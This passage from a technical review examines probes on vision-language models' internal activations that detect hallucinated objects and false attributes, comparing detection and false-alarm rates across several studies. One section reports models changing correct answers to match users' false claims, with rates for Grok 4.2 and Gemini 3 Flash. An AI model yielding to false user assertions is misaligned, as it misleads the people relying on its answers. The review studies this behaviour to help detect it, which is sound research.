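Kim and colleagues say the detector is best suited to objects and relations because VA-QA changes only subjects, verbs and objects, so no pair differs only in colour or material. They expected it to be weak on attributes and were surprised that overall accuracy on SEED-Bench's attribute questions rose in all four models, though the "yes" accuracies in the table show part of the trade-off. Adding attribute questions to the training data raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on held-out attribute questions from 62.3 to 66.9 percent, still below the 75 percent that always answering "no" would achieve. With more varied training data, Qwen2-VL's detector also became less cautious on POPE, and its accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 85.5 to 86.6 percent, close to the model's 86.8 percent without the detector.

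The same detector can check captions while a model writes them. After each new word, it reads the neurons at that word, and if it flags the word as absent, the model replaces it with the next most likely word. On the sentence-level measure of CHAIR, which compares the objects in captions with those annotated in the image, errors fell from 65.2 to 49.4 percent in InstructBLIP but only from 60.0 to 58.6 percent in LLaVA-1.5.

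Kim and colleagues noticed that the neurons' activations weaken as a caption gets longer, so they hid all but the most recent sentence when reading the activations. Position is a known problem for caption detectors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven other detectors on six models. The best had an average AUROC of 0.813, while an object's position relative to the caption's length gave 0.805 without any information about the image or the words. Shorter captions can therefore contain fewer errors because they end sooner, and Kim and colleagues' detector cut the average caption length in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 176 to 136.

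### Absent words in true statements

The correct answer to a question can be "yes" even if the question mentions something absent from the image, as long as it doesn't imply that the thing is there. Kim and colleagues give the example of an empty clothes hanger and the question "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" On a set of such questions, the detector's answers were correct 90 percent of the time for LLaVA-1.5, 96 percent for Qwen2-VL and 98 percent for mPLUG-Owl2. Many of the caption detectors that Hsu and colleagues tested did much worse, often flagging words that weren't claims.

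This result is useful for checking what users say, but it complicates the explanation of the neurons. If they responded simply to the absence of whatever a word names, the detector should have flagged "clothes". They may instead respond to whether the word fits the image in the context of the sentence, or partly to whether the model is about to answer "no". The second possibility can't fully explain their activations, because Kim and colleagues found that absent words activated the neurons strongly even when the model's probability of answering "no" was low.

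## How accurate probes are when the model affirms the false claim

A probe is most useful when the model affirms the false claim, for example by answering "brown" when asked the colour of the dog in a photo of an empty kitchen. If the model replies that there is no dog, a warning adds nothing. A probe's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy when the model affirms the claim.

Suppose a model rejects 80 of 100 claims about absent objects and accepts 95 of 100 claims about present ones. A probe that only copies the model's answer is right in 175 of 200 cases, or 87.5 percent, but catches none of the 20 false affirmations. Another probe might flag as absent 15 of those 20 objects and 65 of the 80 that the model rejected, and accept 95 of the 100 present ones. Its accuracy is also 87.5 percent, so distinguishing the two probes requires breaking down accuracy by the model's answer.

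AUROC has the same weakness. *CLOSE* tested how well a model's own probability of answering "yes" separates real objects from false ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, although the models still answered "yes" for 38 to 56 percent of the false objects. A probe that only reproduced this probability would get the same high AUROC without adding anything to what the model already outputs.

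Two rates avoid the problem, because both consider only claims that the model affirmed:

detection rate = false affirmations that the probe flags / all false affirmations

false-alarm rate = true affirmed claims that the probe flags / all true affirmed claims

A probe that copies the model's answer has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of zero. A probe that flags claims at random has the same rate for both. If the detection rate is clearly higher, the probe has found something that the model's answer doesn't show.

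### What published totals imply

Few studies report these rates, but ordinary accuracy figures set limits on them. Let r be the share of absent claims that the model rejects, and d the share that the detector flags. The claims that the model rejected can account for at most r of the detector's flags. The remaining d − r must fall on claims that the model affirmed, which make up 1 − r of the total. Therefore

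detection rate ≥ (d − r) / (1 − r).

The rate is highest if as many of the detector's flags as possible are on false affirmations. It then equals d / (1 − r), or 100 percent if that fraction exceeds 1.

The false-alarm rate has similar limits. If, of the objects that are present, the model affirms a share a and the detector accepts a share s, the rate is at least (a − s) / a, or zero if s exceeds a, and at most (1 − s) / a.

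*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* gives all four totals for its neuron-based detector. The table shows the formulas applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, with all figures in percent.

| Test | Absent claims the model rejects | Absent claims the detector flags | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA-QA | 48.0 | 77.5 | 57 to 100 | 6 to 11 |
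| R-Bench | 39.3 | 51.7 | 20 to 85 | 6 to 11 |
| Adversarial POPE | 68.8 | 91.5 | 73 to 100 | 14 to 24 |

In all three tests, the lowest possible detection rate is above the highest possible false-alarm rate, so the detector must have used information about LLaVA's false affirmations that was missing from LLaVA's answers. This is good evidence of an absence signal, especially since Kim and colleagues trained the detector only on questions that LLaVA answered correctly.

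The true detection rates are probably well below the upper limits. If the detector's flags were unrelated to LLaVA's answers, it would catch 77.5 percent of false affirmations on VA-QA, the same share as it catches of all claims about absent objects. But the claims that LLaVA rejects are probably also easier for the detector, so its rate on false affirmations should be lower. A reasonable guess is 57 to 78 percent on VA-QA, 20 to 52 percent on R-Bench and 73 to 92 percent on adversarial POPE.

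The calculation assumes that both totals come from the same questions and that every answer other than "no" is an affirmation. If LLaVA sometimes gave an unclear answer that was scored as wrong, there were fewer false affirmations than the number used here. The calculation also assumes that the detector alone decides the final answer, as Kim and colleagues describe. If the detector had only changed some of LLaVA's "yes" answers to "no", the lower limit would be the exact detection rate.

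The detector can also get a question right by flagging the wrong word, since one flagged word is enough for a "No". If a question mentions a woman who is in the image and a dress that isn't, and the detector flags only "woman", the question still counts as a success.

For the other five models, the next table gives the lowest possible detection rate followed by the highest possible false-alarm rate, in percent.

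| Model | VA-QA | R-Bench | Adversarial POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 23 / 12 | 0 / 8 | 67 / 25 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 60 / 18 | 32 / 18 | 83 / 28 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49 / 12 | 23 / 20 | 78 / 33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51 / 14 | 9 / 15 | 50 / 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 / 22 | 0 / 19 | 51 / 26 |

The first number is higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on POPE. In the other four, the totals don't show whether the detector caught any false affirmations. For example, Gemma-3 and its detector both rejected 86.7 percent of the mismatching VA-QA questions. They may have rejected the same questions, in which case the detector caught none of Gemma-3's false affirmations, or the detector may have caught all of them.

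The limits are narrowest for models that almost never reject a claim, such as Molmo2-4B, which made up answers to nearly all of Hong and Quan's questions about a black image. Their probe had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99, so it must have flagged at least 98 percent of the black images and about the same share of the made-up answers. However, detecting a black image is much easier than detecting a missing dog.

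### From the first word of the answer to captions

In *The First to Know* (2024), an early study of such signals, Qinyu Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on the scores that a vision-language model gives to every possible first word of its answer. The method is therefore close to probing the final hidden state at the last prompt token. The probes could recognise unanswerable and deceptive questions about images, and the information faded as the model wrote more words. Zhao and colleagues also found that CLIP alone contained a strong signal for these tasks, which suggested that the datasets had shortcuts.

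Much of the later work looked for false objects in the model's own captions. Most of these detectors need labelled examples, from a few thousand object mentions to more than 100,000 samples, according to *CLOSE*. One of them, VGD, uses labelled data on the model's attention. The VGD study found that false objects remain identifiable from internal signals even when the model affirms them confidently. Hong and Quan cite a study by Zhang in which probes on the middle layers recovered the correct answer in many of a model's errors.

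### Objects that the model named itself

*CLOSE*, from November 2026, has the most detailed results on false objects that a model affirms. It covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model wrote captions for photographs from the COCO and AMBER collections. When a caption first mentioned an object, the model also received a separate question, such as "Is there a bench in this image?", with the photograph but without the caption. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave a probability of "yes".

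If the model's caption mentions a bench that isn't in the image and the model also answers "yes" when asked whether there is one, it has affirmed the false object twice. *CLOSE* calls these cases confident hallucinations. The question is neutral, but the model introduced the false object, not a user.

To find such cases, *CLOSE* trains a linear probe, called the scorer, on the hidden state at the first token of the object's name. The scorer doesn't need human labels. It starts from four signs that an object may be false:

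- Image dependence: the hidden state changes little when a plain grey image replaces the photograph.
- Novelty: the hidden state is unlike the ten most similar object mentions from other images.
- Visual drift: since the start of the caption, the hidden state has moved away from the main directions of the image's visual tokens.
- Hesitation: just before the object's name, the logit lens spreads its probability over many different words.

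*CLOSE* ranks all mentions by each sign and adds up the ranks. It labels the riskiest 12.5 percent as false and the safest 50 percent as real, leaves out the rest, and fits a logistic regression. It then chooses labels for the next round by combining the regression's scores, weighted 0.8, with the original ranking, weighted 0.2, and repeats this ten times. Starting with 100 to 200 unlabelled images is enough. It uses human labels only to choose the layers and settings, on a development set of 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images.

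For comparison, *CLOSE* also trained ordinary linear probes on the true labels, keeping all examples from an image in the same fold. At the chosen layer, these probes had an AUROC of 0.919 for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. For Qwen3-VL, on COCO alone, the AUROC rose from 0.898 at layer 4 to 0.929 at layer 20 of 36, then fell to 0.906 at the last layer.

The scorer reached 90 to 94 percent of the labelled probe's AUROC, but this overstates how close the two are because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Over the two collections, the scorer averaged 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-VL, so its improvement over guessing was about 88 and 81 percent of the labelled probe's, respectively. That is still a strong result for a probe trained without labels.

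These AUROCs cover all mentions, so they could partly reflect the model's answer. *CLOSE* therefore also measured the AUROC within groups of mentions to which the model gave similar probabilities of "yes", where a method can't do well just by copying the answer. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, the AUROC within groups was 0.50 to 0.77 using the probability of "yes" alone, and 0.65 to 0.86 after adding the hidden states. For Qwen3-VL on COCO, it was 0.49 to 0.87 using the probability alone and 0.60 to 0.90 with the hidden states.

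The higher figures come from a combined score that weights the rank of the model's answer at 0.7 and the rank of the scorer at 0.3, so they don't measure the accuracy of the hidden-state probe alone. Some groups consist of objects that the model denied when asked, so the ranges cover more than false affirmations.

Across the four models and two collections, the scorer by itself placed 68 to 82 percent of confident hallucinations (the detection rate) among the riskiest 35 percent of mentions, but only 17 to 29 percent of the real objects that the model affirmed (the false-alarm rate). The hidden states therefore clearly contain information that the model's "yes" does not.

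Some of this information may reflect an object's position in the caption, though. False objects made up 3 to 8 percent of mentions in the first third of a caption and 21 to 41 percent in the last third. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, the visual-drift sign separated real from false objects when all positions were pooled, but hardly did so at the same position. A scorer trained partly on this sign may learn that late mentions are more likely to be false. *CLOSE* did not also match mentions by position within the groups of similar answers. An object in a user's question has no caption position, so this part of the signal would not carry over to questions.

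Errors in the labels add further uncertainty. If a bench is visible but missing from the annotations, the model's correct "yes" counts as a confident hallucination, and a probe that treats the bench as real is penalized. The official scoring program also makes mistakes, such as counting the colour orange as a fruit or the words "no dog" as a dog. Such mistakes accounted for 127 of the 440 supposed hallucinations in Qwen3-VL's captions for 500 test images. The development set probably contains similar errors.

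The scorer helped only slightly in practice. *CLOSE* compared the combined score with the model's answer alone at the same number of rejected mentions. Across all four models, the combined score let through 22 fewer false objects on COCO (95 percent interval, 6 to 39). On AMBER it let through 8 fewer, and the interval included zero. The model's answer already ranks most objects well, so hidden states can improve only a limited number of decisions.

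*CLOSE* also shows how text that mentions an object can influence a later answer. In a test on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, each model saw its own caption up to the mention before answering the yes/no question. This raised the share of false objects that the models affirmed by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, and changed the share for real objects by at most 2 points. The models now answered "yes" for 14 to 24 percent of the false objects they had denied when they saw only the image. A user's false claim might have a similar effect, but this test used the model's own text and also changed the format of the conversation.

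The detector in *CLOSE* checks only objects that the model writes, so *CLOSE* did not test it on objects named in a prompt. An answer of "yes" or "no" names no object. When *CLOSE* ran the method on 8,910 POPE questions, the detector never checked an object and the method changed no answers.

### Questions that presuppose the object

*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* uses questions that are closer to a user's false claim. They concern the colour, number, location or state of an object that may be absent, as in "What color is the dog?" The probe reads the object's name in the question before the model answers.

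The two models in the study, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma-4-26B, use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones process each token. In Qwen3-VL-30B, the router gives each of 128 experts a probability, and the 8 most probable ones run. The probe takes all 128 probabilities from each of the 48 layers, for a total of 6,144 inputs. Since the router computes these probabilities from the hidden state, the probe uses the hidden state indirectly.

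The training data were 20,000 pairs of photographs from GQA-Inpaint. One photograph in each pair contained the object, and the other was an edited copy without it. For the analysis of answers, a researcher checked 120 pairs from this collection and 115 from another, OBER. The model answered each question five times. The published accuracies and counts imply the following results for Qwen3-VL-30B:

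| | GQA-Inpaint | OBER |
|---|---|---|
| False affirmations that the probe flagged | 372 or 373 of 377 (99%) | 191 of 191 (100%) |
| Correct answers about present objects that it flagged | 10 of 578 (2%) | 395 of 575 (69%) |

On GQA-Inpaint, the probe separates false affirmations from correct answers almost perfectly. Its perfect detection rate on OBER is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because it flagged 84 percent of all OBER images. Its AUROC on all OBER images, regardless of the model's answer, was 0.81, compared with 0.999 on the GQA-Inpaint test set. A badly placed threshold therefore explains only part of the problem on OBER, since the probe also ranked images less accurately.

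For Gemma-4 on OBER, the probe flagged 29 false affirmations. The published figures only narrow the total to between 29 and 68, so the detection rate was at least 43 percent. The false-alarm rate was 31 to 33 percent. The gap between the two rates could be small or large, depending on how many of Gemma's unflagged errors concerned absent objects.

The number of independent cases is smaller than the counts, because five answers about the same image tend to be alike. Half of the 120 GQA-Inpaint pairs came from the data used to set the probe's threshold.

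A more serious concern is that the probe may detect editing rather than the object's absence. Every photograph without the object is an edited copy and every photograph with it is an original, so a probe could classify them all correctly from traces of the editing software. The wording of the question can't explain the result, since both photographs in a pair get the same question. As expected, a probe on the word vectors before the first layer had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

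The results by layer add to this concern. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* also trained probes directly on Qwen's hidden states at the object's name. The AUROC was 0.995 after the first layer, when only one attention step had carried information from the image to the object's name, and no later layer exceeded 0.999. Kim and colleagues found most of their absence-sensitive neurons in the middle layers, and *CLOSE* also got its best results there. A general trace of editing would be easier to detect in the first layer than a comparison between a particular word and the image. But Qwen3-VL may recognise some objects very early, so these results don't prove that the probe detects editing.

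Asking about an object still visible in the edited photograph would show whether the probe detects absent objects or traces of editing. If the editing removed a dog but left a chair, a probe that detects absent objects should flag only "dog", while one that detects editing would flag both. AUROC may have dropped on OBER because the probe had learned traces specific to GQA-Inpaint, but new kinds of photographs or objects could also explain the drop. Until someone runs this control, the 99 percent detection rate is weak evidence that probes can detect absent objects in unedited photographs.

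### Claims that a user asserts

A direct test would have a user claim that an absent object is in the image, for example "There is a dog in this photo. What is it doing?" Researchers would keep only the conversations in which the model accepted the claim, and compare the probe's scores on them with its scores on conversations in which the model accepted a true claim. Such a study may exist, but none described so far includes this test.

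Islam and colleagues studied users who assert false claims, but their main experiments used no probe, and the claims were wrong answers to questions rather than mentions of absent objects. They also tested users who disagree after the model has answered correctly. When the user simply stated the wrong answer, Grok 4.2 changed its answer to match 53 percent of the time if the claim came with the question and 31 percent if it came after a correct answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 31 and 40 percent. A probe tested on one form of pressure may therefore face quite different errors under the other.

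Their practice of testing only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure would suit a probe study. If the model then accepts the user's false claim, the error is unlikely to come simply from misperceiving the image. Misperception may explain the model's errors about the missing aeroplane engines in Guo and colleagues' photographs.

If the user insists that there is a dog after the model has correctly answered "There is no dog", that answer is still in the conversation. A probe on the later tokens could detect the dog's absence from the answer instead of from the image. To check for this, researchers could keep the conversation fixed and replace the photograph with one that contains a dog. If the probe still classifies the dog as absent, it is relying on the text.

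Wang and colleagues have suitable questions about absent objects, and some of the models they tested have public weights. Gemma-3-4B accepted the presupposed look-alike in 253 of 258 cases, so it would provide plenty of false affirmations. But their set has no matching questions that presuppose a present object, so a study using it alone could measure how many false affirmations a probe detects but not how many true claims it wrongly flags.

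In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, the model sees a chest X-ray and a retrieved medical report that contains the false claim. The report is closer to an assertion than a yes/no question is, but a model may treat a document differently from a user who insists. Text-only studies include users with false beliefs, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate a model's agreement with a false belief from its agreement with a true one when the model had to recall a fact. No one has tested whether hidden states separate the two equally well when the evidence is in an image.

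A probe trained on neutral questions might also fail on assertions because "Is there a dog" and "There is a dog" produce different hidden states at "dog", even for the same photograph. This difference could shift all the probe's scores equally, or it could weaken the signal that the object is absent. Measuring AUROC only on assertions would distinguish the two, since a uniform shift leaves AUROC unchanged.

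Such a study would also need many claims, because good models make relatively few errors on neutral questions. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained what a short phrase described, using 10,752 phrases taken from other images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to 15.6 percent of them, Gemma-4-12B to 12.2 percent and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 30.2 percent. Some of these answers may have been right, because the study paired phrases and images automatically and a phrase taken from one image can also fit another.

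A study needs up to 384 false affirmations to estimate a detection rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. At the error rates of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-12B, getting that many would require testing about 2,500 to 3,100 absent objects. With only 25 errors, roughly the number in Mann and colleagues' POPE test of Qwen2-VL, the margin would be about 20 points. Pressure from a user would probably reduce the number of absent objects needed. If the model accepted half of the false claims, fewer than 800 would be enough.

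## False claims about colour, material and other attributes

If a user says that a red car is green, the car is still in the image, and its patches give the visual tokens some evidence for red, which counts against green. A probe can therefore look for the true colour as evidence against the claim. If the user instead claims an object that is missing, there is no true value to look for. A fridge and a table in a kitchen, for example, don't rule out a dog. A probe on the visual tokens can only find that the evidence for a dog is weak everywhere, which could also happen if a dog were there but small or half hidden.

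A score for an object's presence can be inverted to score its absence. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) did this with CLIP in *Negation Through Affirmation*. To score the caption "no chair", they take the strongest evidence e for a chair in any part of the image and compute 2c − e, where c is a reference level between weak and strong evidence. If c is 0.25, an image with chair evidence of 0.30 scores 0.20, and one with 0.20 scores 0.30. The new score adds no information to the old one. Without this correction, CLIP chose the right caption out of four 69.1 percent of the time when that caption mentioned only what was present, but 6.8 percent of the time when it mentioned only what was absent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The errors come partly from CLIP's poor handling of the word "no", so these figures don't measure what its image vectors contain.

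This difference between attributes and objects applies to the visual tokens. The neurons Kim and colleagues identified suggest that the hidden states from the claimed word onward may contain a positive sign of a mismatch even when the claimed object is missing from the image.

A rival value is also useful only if the two values exclude each other. A car can be both red and white, and a steel pan is also metal. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) examined 20 objects that a model had called steel but that were not steel according to the dataset, and 18 of them were visibly metallic. Removing such cases lowered the model's error rate on "steel" from 45.5 to 4.5 percent.

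Zhang and colleagues used Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a set of photographs labelled with the attributes each object has and those it lacks. They asked neutral questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]? Answer yes or no." The table gives the percentage of absent attributes that each model said were present.

| Model | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
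| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 | 25.8 | 32.5 |

### How VELens compares a value with its rivals

*Encoded but Unused* introduced VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), a probe that directly uses rival values. The researchers applied it to LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 6,074 VAW photographs. They asked open questions, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", and listed all the options after each one in random order. There were 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. The researchers left out objects with two values in the same category, so each question had one right answer.

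VELens works in five steps:

1. Take the visual tokens whose patches lie inside a box that annotators drew around the object.
2. At each layer, pass each token's hidden state through the model's output layer and rank the whole vocabulary, as in the logit lens.
3. Find the best-ranked spelling of the value in question ("red", "Red", and both with a leading space), and compute the share of the rivals' spellings that rank below it.
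4. Average these shares over the tokens in the box, which gives one score per layer.
5. Feed the scores from all layers into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the object has the value.

Suppose the value is red. The ten other colours have 40 spellings between them. If 36 of those rank below the highest-ranked spelling of "red" at some token, that token scores 36/40 = 0.9. The score depends only on how "red" ranks against the other colours, not on its rank in the whole vocabulary.

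The regression's training labels record whether the annotators listed the value as present or absent. To check a claim that the car is green, one would enter "green" and see whether the probe classifies it as absent. As in Ko and colleagues' method, the claim only determines which word to look up.

The next table compares VELens with three other methods by AUROC. Ordinary linear probes use the average hidden state inside the box. The probability method uses the highest probability that the logit lens assigns to the value at any token and layer, without comparing it with competing values. The attention method measures how strongly the value's word in the question attends to the box. All results shown use a separate classifier for each value.

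| Method | LLaVA, colour | LLaVA, material | LLaVA, shape | Qwen, colour | Qwen, material | Qwen, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Linear probes | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probability | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Attention | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

VELens clearly outperforms the linear probes on LLaVA, but the two perform about equally on Qwen. The gap between VELens and the probability method suggests that comparing a value with its alternatives helps a great deal, although some of the gap may arise because the probability method reduces all the layers to a single number. Shape is the hardest attribute for most of the methods. A patch from the middle of a table can show that the table is brown and wooden, but the edge must be visible to tell whether it is round.

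Averaging over tokens works better here than taking the maximum because most tokens in the box belong to the object. In a development test on LLaVA with one classifier for all colours, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.95 and the maximum gave 0.75. Ko and colleagues found that the maximum worked better for objects because they had to search the whole image.

VELens's main advantage over linear probes is that it can handle values it was not trained on. A linear probe for red cannot test for purple, but VELens can because "outranks most other colours" means the same thing for every colour. The researchers trained it on all but one value in a category and tested it on the remaining one. A single classifier shared by all the training values did better than averaging the separate classifiers, and both beat the alternatives. VELens also needs little data because it fits about 30 weights, one per layer,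 instead of thousands. A few dozen examples of a new value were enough for good results.

VELens also has a version for objects. Because there is no closed list of alternatives for objects, it compares the object's name with the rest of the vocabulary. Its AUROC was 0.90 on LLaVA and 0.81 on Qwen. The test compared the region inside an object's box with the region outside it, always in a photograph that contained the object, so these figures do not measure how well VELens detects missing objects. The researchers suggest using VELens for questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" and "Is the car yellow?", but they did not test either use.

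### How many errors leave the evidence unused

When a model gives the wrong colour, either its visual tokens lack evidence for the right one, or they contain that evidence and the model fails to use it. *Encoded but Unused* estimates μ, the share of errors in which the model fails to use encoded evidence. The researchers counted an error as having encoded evidence if the probe found evidence for both the object and its true value, which it did for 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

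The probe makes mistakes, so these shares could be too high or too low. To bound μ, the researchers altered the images in two ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. They blurred everything outside the box to make the object stand out, and they added noise inside the box to weaken the evidence. Let d be the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence on the original images, d₊ the share after blurring the surroundings, and d₋ the share after adding noise. The theorem is

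1 − (1 − d) / (1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊.

It depends on two conditions, which the researchers together call probe dominance. When the evidence is encoded, the probe must find it at least as often as it does after the surroundings are blurred. When the evidence is missing, the probe must find nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy images.

Suppose the probe finds evidence in 80 of 100 errors on the original images, in 90 after blurring and in 50 after adding noise. It then finds none in 20 of the original images and in half of the noisy ones. By assumption, it also finds none in at least half of the cases where the evidence is truly missing. More than 40 such cases would produce more than 20 original images with no evidence found, so at most 40 errors can lack the evidence, and μ is at least 60 percent. The upper bound follows in the same way and is 80/90, or 89 percent.

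With the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. These figures imply that, after the noise was added, the probe missed the evidence in about 69 percent of LLaVA's errors and 77 percent of Qwen's. The bounds are sensitive to those rates. If the probe found no evidence in only half of the cases where it was truly missing, the lower bound would be 69 percent for LLaVA and 40 percent for Qwen. Stronger noise would raise the bounds, because the probe would miss more. The researchers chose a moderate level at which the right answer was still visible.

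Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows which errors truly lack the evidence. Its second part may be wrong, because a visual token that represents a banana may rank "yellow" above other colours just because the two words often occur together. The probe would then find evidence for yellow even if the token contained nothing about the banana's colour. Most bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow, so this shortcut would usually give the right answer. Heavy noise cut the probe's detection rate on LLaVA's errors to 10.4 percent, but it also made the objects hard to recognise, so the drop doesn't rule out the shortcut.

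The colour labels are another problem because the dataset merges beige into white, silver into gray and tan into brown. If a model calls a beige sofa brown, the study counts an error, and the probe may well find evidence for white. Some of the "unused" evidence could come from such disagreements over names, as with steel.

The researchers also tried to make the models use the evidence. They increased attention from text tokens to the object's box at every layer, multiplying the box's weight relative to other positions by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others, but it also made 4.7 percent of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had found evidence is consistent with the probe detecting evidence the models can use. However, objects with detectable evidence may also be larger or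 clearer, which would make their errors easier to correct by any method.

### Materials that the model can't report

Zhang and colleagues think models wrongly affirm colours and states mostly because the threshold is badly placed, since the models' scores tended in the right direction but not far enough. But for some materials, including rubber, paper and leather, they found that the score for "yes" against "no" in the final layers was too unreliable for any threshold to work well.

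They argue that the image explains these errors better than language habits do, because the score with the image correlates strongly with false affirmations (0.76 to 0.84), while the score with a blank gray image hardly does (0.07 to 0.18). However, the score with the image determines whether the model answers "yes", so it correlates with wrong "yes" answers almost automatically.

Their probe result is more useful here. A supervised probe on layer 28 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 36 layers lowered the rate of false affirmations about materials by 10.8 percentage points and raised the rate of missed materials by 5.6 points. On their full set of 1,448 absent and 969 present materials, that would be about 156 fewer false affirmations and 54 more misses. So even for materials, a probe can read some of the evidence before the last layers. The model answered yes/no questions about a named absent attribute,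 which is closer to checking a user's claim than the VELens test is, although no one asserted that the attribute was present.

### Recoloured objects

Pictures of objects in unusual colours stop a model from correctly guessing the colour from the object's name, such as "yellow" from "banana". For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) collected web pictures showing objects that have a typical colour against white backgrounds. They used software to outline each object, then changed its hue but kept its texture and shading, producing pictures such as blue strawberries.

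Models usually reported the new colour of a recoloured object. Asked "What color is this strawberry?", three models were right on 82 to 84 percent of the recoloured pictures, compared with 82 to 87 percent of the originals. Many of the errors were disagreements over names, such as gold and orange. The models rarely answered with the colour they had learned to expect instead of the one shown. More often, the colour in the picture overrode what they had learned. Asked what colour most strawberries are, the models were right 84 to 87 percent of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 38 to 47 percent with a recoloured one.

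Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used 493 of these recoloured pictures to study ten models. They asked "What color is the banana?" and compared the scores of "blue" and "yellow" at the last prompt token after the final layer. If "blue" scored higher, they counted the model as following the image, and otherwise as following its prior, meaning what it had learned to expect.

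They then trained logistic regression probes at ten depths, using five folds. The table gives the results for the seven smaller models. The two probability columns show the probe's average confidence in the visual attribute at a relative depth of 0.1.

| Model | AUROC at depth 0.1 | AUROC at depth 0.5 | Probability, model followed image | Probability, model followed prior | Cases that followed prior |
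|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 212 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 22 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 137 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 0.797 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.939 | 0.987 | 0.653 | 0.650 | 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.865 | 0.991 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 136 |

The probe's AUROC was above 0.86 in every model a tenth of the way through the layers. Its average probability was about the same whether the model followed the image or its prior, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe these averages as accuracy. They conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to use it.

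The probes may not have detected colour. The paper describes the label only as the visual attribute and doesn't specify the token position. Its limitations section recommends probes trained on specific attribute labels as a sharper test, which suggests that these probes separated recoloured pictures from originals. If so, they may have detected that an object looked odd or edited rather than that it was blue. The same doubt applies to the edited photographs in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*.

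The division into successes and failures is also doubtful for some models. InternVL2 counted as following its prior in 43 percent of cases, yet when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured accuracy on 293 of the pictures for another experiment, it was right 83.6 percent of the time. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the word for the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th at the position they measured. The models were presumably about to begin with another word, such as "The", so comparing "blue" and "yellow" there is weak evidence of which colour they would go on to name. Many of InternVL2's 212 failures may therefore have been correct answers, which could explain why the probe's confidence was the same for failures as for successes. The models with clearer answers have only 22 to 59 failures each.

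A second measure is consistent with the probe results. The distance between the hidden states for a recoloured picture and its original barely predicted whether the model would follow the image (AUROC 0.528). However, this distance includes every difference between the two runs, so it could miss a weakness in the colour signal itself.

### Replacing the whole sequence or only the last token

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used activation patching on nine of the models, using 100 pictures per model. They ran a model on the yellow banana, saved its hidden states at one layer, and inserted them at the same layer while the model processed the blue banana. The layer was near the depth where the visible colour first overtook the expected one in the logit lens.

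Replacing the hidden states at every position changed the answer from the visible colour to the expected one in 60 to 84 percent of cases. Replacing only the last token's hidden state did so in 0 to 1 percent. The first figure is weak evidence that the chosen layer controls the answer, although the researchers present it as proof. If every hidden state at a layer matches the run on the yellow banana, all the later layers receive the same input as in that run and must produce the same first word, so the result would be similar at any layer.

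Replacing only the visual tokens changed 51 to 84 percent of the answers, nearly as many as the full replacement in most models, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent. At this depth, the models' answers evidently still depended on the colour in the visual tokens. If only the last token is replaced, later layers can get the blue from the image again. This fits the VELens result that the object's region contains usable evidence about its colour.

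The researchers also tried to strengthen the visible colour by adding the average difference between recoloured and original runs to every token. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models. All the test pictures were recoloured, so this change might harm answers about objects in their usual colours.

### When the prompt states a false colour

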